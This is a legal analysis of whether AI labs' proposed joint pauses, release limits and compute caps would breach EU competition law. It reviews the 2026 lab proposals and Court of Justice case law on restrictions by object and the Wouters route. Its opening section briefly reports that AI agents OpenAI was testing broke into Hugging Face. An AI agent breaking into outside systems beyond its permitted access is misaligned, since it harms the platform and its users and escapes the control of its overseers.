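# Would a Joint Pause or Release Limit Agreed by AI Labs Be a Restriction of Competition by Object under EU Law?

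## What have AI labs proposed to do together, and what does EU competition law ask about it?

EU competition law is based on the idea that rival firms decide separately what to make, how much of it, and when to sell it. The main rule on agreements between rivals is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which prohibits those that restrict competition unless they meet the conditions of an exemption. In 2026 the heads of several frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began to argue publicly that their industry should slow down together so that safety work can keep up. An agreement to do this would commit rivals to do less, or to do it later, than each would have done alone. No EU court or competition authority appears to have ruled on such an agreement.

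The simplest agreement is to delay release. Three labs that have each finished a new model might agree that none will offer its model to customers before 1 March, or before outside testers have cleared all three. Labs can also agree to withhold a capability, so that each releases when it likes but ordinary customers get a version that will not, for instance, find and exploit flaws in software. Both are release limits. A joint pause is any agreement among labs to stop or slow training or development. One form is a compute cap, which applies before there is a model to sell. The labs agree not to train any model with more than a set number of floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The EU's AI Act already contains such a number. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

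Customers have already faced a delayed release and withheld capabilities, but US officials, rather than rival labs, caused these restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the US government had forced OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers, and that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

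### What the labs have proposed

An open letter called unsuccessfully for a pause in 2023. The idea came back in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Employees of several labs signed a letter that, according to Fortune, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing progress across the whole frontier. A letter from employees does not bind the labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a podcast around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

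The fullest proposal came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he calls recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps. Each lab would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Labs in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states, especially China. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a version with checkpoints, where a model that reaches a defined level of capability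 must show specific safety properties before it can advance or go on sale.

Only the middle step is an agreement between competitors, and Amodei conceded that some forms of it are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, governments would only have to permit the labs' safety discussions, not take part in them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, such commitments can look like agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Amodei also asked for regulation of all US frontier companies, which needs no agreement between labs. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion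 piece, he calls this the most effective method of pacing because it reaches those unwilling to cooperate.

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Constantin reports that Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". But neither of them named a limit on what his company would train or sell.

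The labs have made more progress on a joint institution than on any joint limit. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the model is FINRA, the private organisation that supervises brokers in the United States, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, citing The Information, lists the functions under discussion, none of which is a pause. They are support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, methods for carrying out the labs' earlier voluntary promises, and accreditation of auditors. Membership was still open at that point, and the planners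 did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluation. Meta and Nvidia oppose the body because they say it would shield the three largest labs from smaller rivals, as Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports. Both companies did sign the White House accord of 29 September, alongside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes it as a voluntary document on internal controls and outside audits, in which the companies also agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

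On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more concrete plan, and the two differ on who should decide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a statute with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Diario TI's comparison of the two plans, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, reports that the law would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, and would let public agencies or licensed third parties block training or deployment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a 14-day wait for its own models and delayed pretraining of its next one by at least six weeks.

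OpenAI wants the labs themselves to agree on limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Diario TI, the limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Capability would be measured by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, together with other evaluations. Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role and didn't specify the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. They also committed OpenAI to publishing its perplexity figures, which are commercially sensitive. Of the labs' proposals, this is the closest to an agreement between competitors about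 how good their products may be.

No lab appears to have proposed a compute cap as a contract between firms. The closest idea is one Altman put to OpenAI's staff in October, according to Infobae, citing The Information. He suggested an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing power. States would have to set up such a body.

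### Article 101 in outline

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices that may affect trade between Member States and have as their object or effect the restriction of competition within the EU's internal market. Its examples include arrangements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment".

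The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Höfner and Elser* (1991) that an undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status and however it is financed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social mission as well as to profit, but it is an undertaking because it sells access to its models. Google and Google DeepMind belong to one group and count as one undertaking, so an understanding between them is not an agreement between competitors. Firms that check whether labs are keeping to a pause could also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld the liability of a consultancy that had organised meetings and kept records for a cartel of chemical producers, although it made no chemicals itself. An evaluator that knowingly polices an unlawful limit for several labs might be liable on the same basis,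 but one that a single lab invites in would not be.

An agreement under Article 101 needs only a shared intention to behave in a certain way on the market. It does not have to be binding, and in 1970 the Court treated a "gentlemen's agreement" among quinine producers as an agreement. A limit adopted under the White House accord could therefore fall under Article 101 even though the accord is voluntary. Rules that a standards body such as the planned authority adopts for its members could be decisions by an association of undertakings. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the Court described a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. It held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough.

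A decision that a lab takes alone is lawful under Article 101, even if it responds to what a rival has done, because firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct. Anthropic's 14-day wait is such a decision, and on its face so is Altman's promise to match Amodei on evaluators. The European Commission, which enforces the EU competition rules together with national authorities, accepts in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that a genuinely public announcement by one firm is generally not a concerted practice. But it leaves room for a different finding where rivals answer one another's announcements until they reach a common understanding. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, quotes one market-leading lab as expecting to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If rivals publicly accepted such an offer,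 it would be hard to describe the labs as acting alone.

Conduct that legislation requires, leaving firms no choice, is also outside the prohibition, as the Court explained in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997). So it matters whether a proposal is addressed to governments or to other labs. A 60-day wait would raise a question under Article 101 if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it in a memorandum, but not if an EU statute required it. EU law currently imposes no such wait. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, points out that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product goes on the market.

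Once there is coordination, the authority can show in two ways that it restricts competition. An agreement is a restriction by object if its nature is harmful enough to competition that nobody has to prove its actual effects. Otherwise, the authority or claimant must show a restriction by effect, meaning actual or likely harm compared with what would have happened without the agreement. That comparison would be laborious for a joint pause, because somebody would have to reconstruct which models each lab would have released, when, how good they would have been and at what price, in a market where the leading model changes within months.

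Restrictions of both kinds can in principle be exempted under Article 101(3). The parties must prove that their agreement brings efficiencies, that consumers receive a fair share of them, that every restriction is indispensable, and that competition remains in a substantial part of the market. Since 2004 firms have had to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions that year, so labs cannot get a European counterpart to Amodei's waiver, and that the EU's one soft safe harbour for standards among competitors covers sustainability. Under the Wouters case law, some restrictions that serve a public interest fall outside Article 101(1) altogether, but since December 2023 this has not applied to restrictions by object.

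Being mostly American would not protect the labs from EU competition law. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the Court applied the prohibition to producers outside what was then the Community because they had carried out their price agreement by selling inside it. A release limit fits that test awkwardly, since the labs would carry it out by not selling. The Court's later judgment in *Intel* (2017) largely resolves this difficulty, because it confirms that EU law also applies where conduct abroad will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. *Wood Pulp* is also relevant to the US waiver. Some of the producers relied on an American statute that exempted export cartels from US antitrust law, but the Court held that the statute did not conflict with Community law because it permitted such cartels without requiring them. The Court would probably treat a waiver that merely allows labs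 to talk the same way.

The Commission can fine an undertaking up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year. This limit is based on the whole group's worldwide revenue, so for Google it would depend on the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, not just on sales of AI models. Anyone harmed by the agreement, such as a business that had to wait for a model, can sue for compensation in national courts, and the participants are in general jointly liable for the whole loss. Article 101(2) also makes the agreement void, so courts could not enforce an unlawful pause against a lab that broke it.

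Huijts, one of the few lawyers to have examined Amodei's proposal under Article 101, sees a risk where coordination restricts innovation or disadvantages new entrants. Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects incumbents, but a joint pause may both serve safety and limit output or protect incumbents. If competing labs agreed on a joint pause or a release limit, would EU law class the agreement as a restriction by object, or would an authority have to prove its effects? How would the answer affect the defences open to the labs and their exposure to fines and claims?

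## How do EU courts decide that an agreement restricts competition by object?

The Court of Justice of the European Union asks whether an agreement reveals, in itself, "a sufficient degree of harm to competition". This test leaves open how much harm is sufficient and how to recognise it without looking at effects. The leading judgment on both points is *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v European Commission* (2014), known as Cartes Bancaires. It concerned rivals who adopted a rule that discouraged some of them from selling more and gave a legitimate reason for it. AI labs that agreed on a pause would be in a similar position.

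### The French bank-card fees

France's main banks set up the Groupement des cartes bancaires in 1984 so that a card from one bank would work in the shops and cash machines of all the others. Its members issued cards to customers, and they also signed up shops and ran cash machines, which the trade calls acquiring. The system needs both activities, because how many people carry a card depends on how many shops accept it, and vice versa.

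In 2002 the group adopted three charges (Canapa, 2016, *Groupement des Cartes Bancaires (referral to the General Court)*). A bank whose share of the system's acquiring was less than half its share of the issuing had to pay up to €11 per card. New members paid €50,000 to join and €12 for each active card they issued in their first three years, and more if they tripled their cards between the third year and the sixth. Members that had been nearly inactive and then began issuing many cards also paid a fee per card. The group shared the proceeds of the first charge among the banks that did not have to pay it, which could spend the money as they liked.

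The group said it was correcting free-riding by banks that issued cards and left others to bear the cost of recruiting shops. The European Commission thought the real aim was to hold back newcomers, in particular large retailers, online banks and foreign banks. It had seized documents in which some of the main banks talked of impeding new entrants, protecting their own revenue and limiting price cuts. In 2007 it found that the fees restricted competition both by object and by effect, and ordered the group to withdraw them.

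The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the Commission's decision in 2012 solely on the ground that the agreement restricted competition by object. It reasoned that judges need not interpret the object category narrowly, and that an agreement falls within it if it is capable of harming competition. The fees easily met that standard, since a new bank had to pay them or issue fewer cards.

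The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in September 2014 because the General Court had explained why the fees could restrict competition, but not why the restriction was harmful enough to make an inquiry into effects unnecessary. The Court of Justice also held that judges must read the by-object category narrowly, because a broad category would let the Commission escape its duty to prove the effects of agreements that nobody had shown to be harmful by nature.

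The Court of Justice found another error in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had relied on market data, statements by banks and the seized documents to show that the fees left newcomers with a poor choice. The Court of Justice accepted that the fees might hinder new entrants or even drive them out of the system, but it classed this as a finding about effects. So if an authority needs evidence of how firms would respond to a rule before it can show any harm, the rule is probably not a restriction by object.

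The General Court had also looked only at card issuing, because that was the market where the Commission alleged harm. The Court of Justice held that courts must consider all relevant aspects of the context, whether or not they belong to that market, and here issuing and acquiring depended on each other. From the facts found, a court could infer at most that the group wanted a financial contribution from banks that benefited from others' efforts, which is not harmful to competition by its nature.

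The Commission had compared the fees to the scheme in the 2008 BIDS case, in which Irish beef processors aimed to cut processing capacity by about a quarter by encouraging some firms to leave the market. The Court of Justice rejected the comparison. The French fees did encourage banks not to issue more than a certain number of cards, but they were meant to achieve a particular ratio between issuing and acquiring, not to remove capacity or competitors. A rule that discourages rivals from expanding is therefore not always a restriction by object, and the court has to examine what the rule is meant to do to the market.

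Although the banks won the argument about object, the Court of Justice sent the case back for a decision on effects, and in June 2016, as Canapa reports, the General Court held that the fees did restrict competition. The fees raised new banks' costs, so those banks had to charge more for their cards or issue fewer of them. This protected the income of some established banks and held back the technical development of cards. The General Court also refused an exemption under Article 101(3), because it examined the evidence for the free-riding explanation that had helped the banks on object and found no risk that free-riding would reduce members' investment.

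The group had notified its fees thirteen and a half years earlier, and they had applied for only about seventeen months. An authority that had to prove the effects of a 90-day pause would probably still be gathering evidence long after the pause ended.

### Content, context and aims

To decide whether an agreement is harmful by nature, a court examines its content, its economic and legal context, and its objectives. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest recent statement of this test in *European Superleague Company* (2023), known as the Super League judgment, where it also confirmed that the Wouters route is not available for restrictions by object. Several of Europe's richest football clubs had planned their own competition. The rules of FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, required their prior approval for any new competition and allowed them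 to punish clubs and players who took part in an unapproved one.

**Content** is what the parties have undertaken to do. The Court of Justice's primary examples of restrictions by object are cartels between competitors that lead to price fixing, limits on production capacity or the allocation of customers. The Court reasoned that such conduct tends to raise prices or reduce production, so that customers get less. Other conduct can have an anticompetitive object "in certain cases", without being as harmful as a cartel. The Court's examples are agreements that lead to competitors being excluded from a market, and some decisions by associations of undertakings.

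This list is shorter than the one in Article 101(1), whose examples cover restrictions by effect as well as by object. A joint pause that limits technical development resembles one of those examples, but anyone arguing that it restricts competition by object must still show that it is harmful by nature.

**Context** covers the nature of the product and how the market is actually structured and works. Judges use it to check whether an agreement would work in its own setting as agreements of that kind usually do. This includes asking whether the parties could have competed at all. If a government order already barred two labs from releasing their models until June, a promise between them not to release before June would have little competition to restrict. The Court said in Super League, however, that nobody has to examine the agreement's effects at this stage, "be they actual or potential,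 or negative or positive".

In the football case, the Court accepted that football needs common rules and a shared calendar, and that requiring prior approval of new competitions is legitimate in principle. But FIFA and UEFA also organised competitions themselves, and their rules contained no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria for approving other organisers' competitions. That gave them the power to decide which rivals could enter their market and on what terms. The Court concluded that such rules have the object of preventing competition, whatever reasons the governing bodies gave. A comparable arrangement in AI would be a body in which the leading labs decide when other developers may release their models.

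**Objectives** are the part of the test that the labs would most want to rely on, but the Court's definition makes this difficult. It looks at the conduct's objective aims "from a competition standpoint", meaning what the agreement is designed to do to rivalry between the parties, or between them and others. The Court added that neither the absence of a subjective intention to restrict competition nor the pursuit of certain legitimate objectives is decisive.

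An authority can prove a restriction by object without proving that the parties intended harm, but it may use evidence of their intentions. In Cartes Bancaires, the Court of Justice held that such evidence is not enough by itself, so the seized documents could not justify the finding of a restriction by object. An email in which a lab's executive welcomes a pause because it will slow a rival would support a case against the labs, but the authority would still have to show that the agreement was by its nature harmful to competition.

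After its examination, the authority or court must state precisely why the conduct is harmful enough to be a restriction by object. The General Court failed to do this in 2012.

### How much experience of harm does an authority need?

Courts skip the analysis of effects because experience has shown what certain agreements do. In Cartes Bancaires, the Court said experience shows that price-fixing cartels reduce production and raise prices. It took the idea further in Budapest Bank (2020), where Hungarian banks had agreed in 1996 on a single interchange fee for both Visa and Mastercard payments. A shop's bank pays this fee to the cardholder's bank on each purchase.

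The agreement looked like a price agreement between competitors because it ended competition over the fee, but Lexxion's *Restrictions of competition by object and multi-sided platforms* explains that it may have promoted competition on other terms. The Court asked for "sufficiently solid and reliable" experience of harm, as quoted in Allen & Overy's *ECJ tightens preconditions for finding by object antitrust law infringements*. Without it, Bristows' *More objects and effects under Article 101* notes, an authority has to assess the agreement's effects. The Court left the final decision to the Hungarian judges.

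Michal Bobek, the advocate general who gave the Court an independent opinion on the case, compared identifying a restriction by object to recognising a fish. If something looks and smells like a fish, nobody needs to dissect it unless it has some odd feature, such as floating in the air.

The requirement of experience does not protect AI labs merely because no authority has ever dealt with a joint pause in AI development. In Lundbeck (2021), a case about payments to makers of generic medicines to stay off the market, the Court held that an agreement can be a restriction by object even if the Commission has never condemned one of the same type. The test is whether the particular agreement has the characteristics that make such conduct harmful.

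It is hard to decide what kind of agreement the experience must cover. There is no experience of AI labs agreeing to stop training while evaluators check a model for dangerous capabilities, but a great deal of competitors agreeing to supply less or to supply later. Budapest Bank suggests that a court should not stop at the broader description, because the Hungarian agreement fitted the description "competitors agree on a fee" but this did not decide the case. However, the Court had a reason to look at the details in that case, because there was evidence that the agreement might have helped competition in the same payment system.

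### Pro-competitive effects and reasonable doubt

Courts consider effects in one limited way when deciding whether an agreement restricts competition by object. In Generics (UK) v CMA (2020), the Court considered deals in which GlaxoSmithKline, which sold the antidepressant paroxetine, had paid makers of generic versions that agreed to stay out of the market. The companies said the deals had benefits, and the Court held that judges must take account of pro-competitive effects as part of the context. The parties must prove these effects, which have to be specific to the agreement and significant enough to raise a reasonable doubt that it is sufficiently harmful to competition. The Court did not think the benefits in this case were enough, because they appeared minimal and uncertain.

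The Court of Justice said that it was considering an agreement's benefits to competition only to judge how serious the practice was, and therefore how it had to be proved. It said that EU law has no equivalent under Article 101(1) of the "rule of reason" in US antitrust law, under which a court weighs those benefits against the agreement's harms. If the parties raise enough doubt about whether the agreement restricts competition by object, they do not win outright, and the authority has to examine the agreement's effects.

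De Bandt's *Stricter conditions for finding a restriction of competition “by object”* describes the same reasoning in Budapest Bank, decided two months later. If the uniform fee may have intensified competition or kept fees from rising too high, an authority can condemn the agreement only after assessing its effects. In both cases the relevant benefits were to competition, such as lower prices or stronger rivalry. The Court did not have to decide whether other kinds of benefit count, such as a lower risk that a model helps someone attack a power grid.

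### A shorter inquiry for familiar cartels

Courts can examine context briefly when the cartel is of the most familiar kind. In Toshiba (2016), Japanese makers of power transformers had agreed to stay out of Europe while European makers stayed out of Japan. Toshiba argued that this restricted nothing, because high barriers kept the Japanese producers out of Europe anyway. The Court held that for market-sharing agreements, courts may limit the analysis of context to what is strictly necessary to establish a restriction by object. It was enough that the barriers to entry were not insurmountable. The agreement was good evidence that the two sides saw each other as possible competitors, since firms have little reason to promise to stay out of a market they could never enter.

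Toshiba and Cartes Bancaires are consistent if a restriction needs less contextual analysis the more obviously harmful it is, which is the lesson that Ashurst, a law firm, draws from a 2026 judgment. A court that initially saw a joint pause as a plain agreement to limit production would look only briefly at the state of the AI industry. If it saw the pause as something unfamiliar, it would have to study how labs compete and what the pause would change, and it might well find that it needed evidence of effects.

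### Who has to prove what

Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main statute on enforcing the competition rules, puts the burden of proving an infringement on the authority or claimant that alleges it. The Commission would have to prove that a joint pause is a restriction by object. So would a customer suing for compensation, unless the Commission had already found an infringement, because national courts cannot contradict its decision. The Court held in E.ON Energie (2012) that the accused firm gets the benefit of any doubt left in the judges' minds. The firms bear the burden of proof only if they claim the exemption in Article 101(3).

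The EU courts must also review the Commission's decisions in depth. In Cartes Bancaires, the Court of Justice criticised the General Court for repeating parts of the Commission's decision instead of testing whether the evidence supported it. The Commission has some latitude on economic questions, but the judges must still verify that its evidence is accurate, complete and capable of supporting its conclusions.

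In practice, firms need to defend their agreement before the burden of proof formally shifts to them. *Case C-228/18, Budapest Bank* (2020), a post on the competition-law blog Chilling Competition, says they can present economic analysis showing that the agreement makes sense for some reason other than restricting competition, and can point out that experience has not shown such agreements to be harmful.

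According to the same post, Generics requires authorities to show that an agreement has no plausible purpose other than restricting competition. If that were the general rule, a credible safety purpose would be enough to prevent a finding of restriction by object. But the Court asked a narrower question, which was whether the payments to the generic companies could be explained only by the parties' commercial interest in not competing. In Super League, three years later, it said that pursuing legitimate objectives is not decisive. The two positions are compatible if the alternative explanation has to be about how the market works, as the free-riding explanation was in Cartes Bancaires. A purpose unrelated to competition would then matter much less.

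### What the rulings since 2024 have changed

The Court has applied the Super League test several times without replacing it. Banco BPN (July 2024) concerned Portuguese banks that had told one another the interest margins they planned to charge. The Court held that exchanging confidential and strategic information can be a restriction by object even if the firms agree on nothing else. That ruling could apply to labs that shared their unpublished training schedules to coordinate a pause. In October 2024 the Court found a restriction by object in FIFA rules that deterred clubs from hiring players who had broken their contracts.

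The most important recent judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), because it concerned an agreement that competitors made quickly and publicly in response to an emergency. In March 2020 the Portuguese football league suspended its season because of Covid-19. On 7 April the presidents of the first-division clubs met and announced that no club would hire a player who cited the pandemic to end his contract. Second-division clubs joined the next day. The Portuguese competition authority suspended the measure seven weeks later, and in 2022 it found that the measure restricted competition by object.

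On 30 April 2026 the Court of Justice declined to say whether the authority was right. According to the press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the agreement was equivalent to a no-poach agreement, in which employers promise not to recruit one another's staff, and it manifestly restricted an essential form of competition between clubs. But the Portuguese court also had to consider the pandemic, which does not in itself justify an exception to the prohibition but had fundamentally affected how professional football worked. It also had to consider that the clubs had an aim "objectively favourable to competition", which was to keep squads stable in case the season resumed.

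Commentators disagree about how much the judgment changes. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads it as confirming that no-poach agreements are generally restrictions by object, while leaving real uncertainty about this one. Garrigues' *The EU Court of Justice provides landmark guidance on no-poach agreements* emphasizes that context and objectives may lead to a different conclusion. The headline of Derecho Mercantil España's blog post *Tondela Ruling* (2026) is that the Court now prohibits cartels unless they are benign. That seems too strong, since the Court told the Portuguese judges to consider an aim connected with competition, the resumption of matches between the same teams, and refused to treat the emergency as an excuse. Even so, the judgment helps parties who act in a crisis, because the Court required a closer look at an agreement that resembled a standard restriction by object instead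 of treating it as one automatically.

AI labs could describe the Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed as an exceptional context, as the clubs described the pandemic. They would find it harder to name an aim that favours competition. The clubs restricted recruitment so that they could keep competing on the pitch, whereas a joint pause would restrict competition in the labs' main business.

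The Court gave two more football judgments in July 2026, both about rules for players' agents. *Limits On Sports Agents Might Not Flout EU's Anti-Cartel Rules* (Lennox, 2026) reports that on 9 July the Court said restrictions on agents could escape the prohibition if they protect the public interest. A week later, according to *ECJ Leaves Most FIFA Agent Rules To Lower Courts* (Dourou, 2026), it found that some of FIFA's rules broke EU competition law and left national courts to assess the others.

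Grelier, Gruner Kahn and Akduman (2026) conclude in *ROGON and RRC Sports* that courts have to assess each rule individually to decide whether it is a restriction by object. They also think the judgments may matter for self-regulatory bodies outside sport. On that approach, if an AI safety pact combined incident reporting, outside evaluators and a release limit, a court would assess each of them separately. It might find the reporting duty harmless and the release limit a restriction by object.

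### The test as a checklist

For a joint pause or a release limit, the case law comes down to six questions.

1. **Content.** What does each lab promise to do or not to do? Is the promise a form of price fixing, capacity limitation or customer allocation, does it shut other firms out, or is it something else?
2. **Context.** Would the labs otherwise have competed on the point they have agreed about, given the product and the real conditions of the market? For a familiar type of cartel, a short answer is enough.
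3. **Aims.** What is the agreement designed to do to competition? The labs' good faith and their legitimate objectives count for something but do not decide the matter, and the authority need not prove bad intentions.
4. **Experience.** Is there reliable and robust experience that agreements with these characteristics harm competition?
5. **Doubt.** Have the labs proved pro-competitive effects that are specific to the agreement and significant enough to raise a reasonable doubt about its harmfulness?
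6. **Reasons.** Can the authority state precisely why the agreement is harmful by nature, without relying on evidence of its effects? If it cannot, it has to prove a restriction by effect.

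## Why would a finding of restriction by object close the Wouters route?

AI labs that agreed on a joint pause would say they did it for safety, and EU competition law has allowed arguments of that kind under the Wouters route since 2002. But on 21 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the route is not available for restrictions by object, so labs whose pause fell into that category could not use it, however strong their safety case.

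### The Dutch Bar and the swimmers

J.C.J. Wouters, a Dutch lawyer, wanted to practise in partnership with the accountancy group Arthur Andersen. A regulation of the Netherlands Bar, to which all Dutch lawyers must belong, prohibited them from forming full partnerships with accountants. Wouters argued that the regulation broke the competition rules because lawyers had agreed among themselves to keep a new kind of firm off the market.

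In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice held that the Dutch Bar's regulation banning partnerships between lawyers and accountants was a decision by an association of undertakings, and that the ban was liable to limit production and technical development. Article 101(1) lists such limits among its examples of restrictions, and a joint pause resembles them too. But the Court upheld the ban. Lawyers have to act independently and keep their clients' secrets, and Dutch accountants worked under different legal duties. According to the Court's press release, the Bar could reasonably impose the ban despite its restrictive effects, because the proper practice of the profession required it. Some other Member States allowed such partnerships, but the Court accepted that the Bar was entitled to think nothing milder would work in the Netherlands. Labs defending a pause would want the same latitude to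 judge what was necessary, since they would struggle to prove that a milder precaution would have failed.

The Court extended this reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers, David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, were banned after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone. They argued that the threshold at which the rules presumed doping was too low. The Court held that the anti-doping rules limited athletes' freedom and could restrict competition between them, but fell outside the prohibition because they protected fair sport and the athletes' health.

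Of the older cases, Meca-Medina looks most like an evaluation-triggered pause. In both, someone sets a threshold, tests everyone against it, and excludes those who fail from competition until they comply. But the International Olympic Committee does not compete against the athletes it tests, whereas labs that agreed on a threshold would be setting it for their own products and those of their rivals.

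The Court of Justice now states the reasoning of these cases as three conditions. The agreement must pursue a legitimate public-interest objective that is not itself anticompetitive. The means must be genuinely necessary for that objective. Any restriction inherent in those means must go no further than necessary and, in particular, must not eliminate all competition. Whoever relies on the Wouters route must prove all three, but this is still easier than obtaining an exemption under Article 101(3), whose conditions the Court called "more stringent" in Super League. Labs using the Wouters route would not have to show that a pause made products better or cheaper, or that customers shared in the gains.

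### What the Court decided in December 2023

In Super League, the Court of Justice found that rules of FIFA and UEFA restricted competition by object, then considered whether the Wouters route still applied. It first held that conduct which by its very nature infringes Article 102 TFEU, the prohibition on abuse of a dominant position, cannot use the route, whatever public-interest objectives the firm relies on. Because Articles 101 and 102 must be interpreted consistently, the Court held that the same applies to agreements that are harmful by nature. It also recalled that legitimate objectives are not decisive under Article 101(1). If a good aim cannot prevent a finding of restriction by object, it would be odd for the same aim to cancel that finding one step later.

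The Wouters route therefore does not cover conduct which, "far from merely having the inherent 'effect' of restricting competition", is harmful enough to have that restriction as its object. The Court also held that a judge must first examine whether the conduct restricts competition by object, and may turn to the Wouters conditions only if it does not. A restriction by object can escape the prohibition only through an exemption under Article 101(3).

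The Court repeated this ruling almost word for word in a second case that day. The International Skating Union (ISU) both ran speed-skating events and decided whether anyone else could. *On Thin Ice*, a commentary on the case, explains that the ISU's rules banned athletes from competing in events it had not approved. The Court of Justice agreed with the European Commission that this was a restriction by object, so the ISU could not rely on the Wouters route.

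The ISU had complained that the General Court merged two separate questions, whether the rules restricted competition by object and whether a legitimate aim justified them. The Court of Justice found no error. When an association has power over its competitors' access to the market, judges deciding whether its rules restrict competition by object may consider whether clear, non-discriminatory criteria and proportionate penalties limit that power. At least for rules of this kind, judges may therefore consider some of what a defendant would once have argued under Wouters at this earlier stage.

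The football case also shows how much depends on the classification. A year before the judgment, Athanasios Rantos, the advocate general who advised the Court, examined the same UEFA rules. *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football* recounts that he classed them as restrictive by effect and then argued that legitimate objectives, such as keeping participation dependent on sporting results, could justify them. The Court did not dispute that football has legitimate aims, but it classed the rules as restrictive by object and so never reached that argument.

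### Notaries, lawyers and football transfers

The Court applied the exclusion to two legal professions within five weeks of its sports judgments, so a lab could not easily argue that it covers only sports governing bodies that also run commercial events.

Lithuanian notaries charge fees within a range set by the justice minister. The governing body of their national chamber adopted rules on how to calculate fees in some unclear situations, such as when one mortgage covered several properties. The rules always led to the highest amount in the range. The competition authority fined the chamber and the eight notaries on its governing body. The chamber said it wanted to standardise notarial practice, according to *Wouters Exception for Hardcore Price Fixing?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog. In January 2024 the Court of Justice held that the rules were horizontal price fixing,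 a restriction by object, and refused to consider the chamber's aims under Wouters.

The same judgment affects how large a fine a joint body could face. The Court held that an authority can calculate the fine on an association from the turnover of all its members on the affected market, including members that took no part in the infringement. If a standards authority for AI adopted an unlawful release limit, its own small budget would not cap the fine. The Court did not allow separate fines on the eight notaries merely because they sat on the governing body. MLex reported that a Lithuanian court later cancelled those fines but upheld the one on the chamber.

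A week after the notaries' case, the Court decided *Em akaunt BG* (2024), in which the owner of a car stolen in Bulgaria sued its insurer and claimed about €547 in lawyers' fees. The Sofia District Court thought this excessive and reduced it to about €482, but Bulgarian law did not let judges go below minimum fees set by the Supreme Council of the Legal Profession, whose members are all lawyers elected by their peers. The argument for minimum fees was that they protect the quality of legal services by letting lawyers earn enough to do careful work. Without examining whether that was true, the Court held that minimum fees are a restriction by object whatever their level, so legitimate objectives could not justify them "in any event".

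Having the force of law did not save the Bulgarian minimum fees either. The Court held that national judges must set aside legislation that makes such a price agreement compulsory, because Member States may not deprive the competition rules of their effect. This qualifies the principle that firms are not responsible for conduct that legislation forces on them. If labs agreed a release limit among themselves and a Member State then made it binding, that national law would be open to challenge. The duty to preserve the effect of the competition rules binds Member States, so it would not prevent the EU legislature from setting its own limit.

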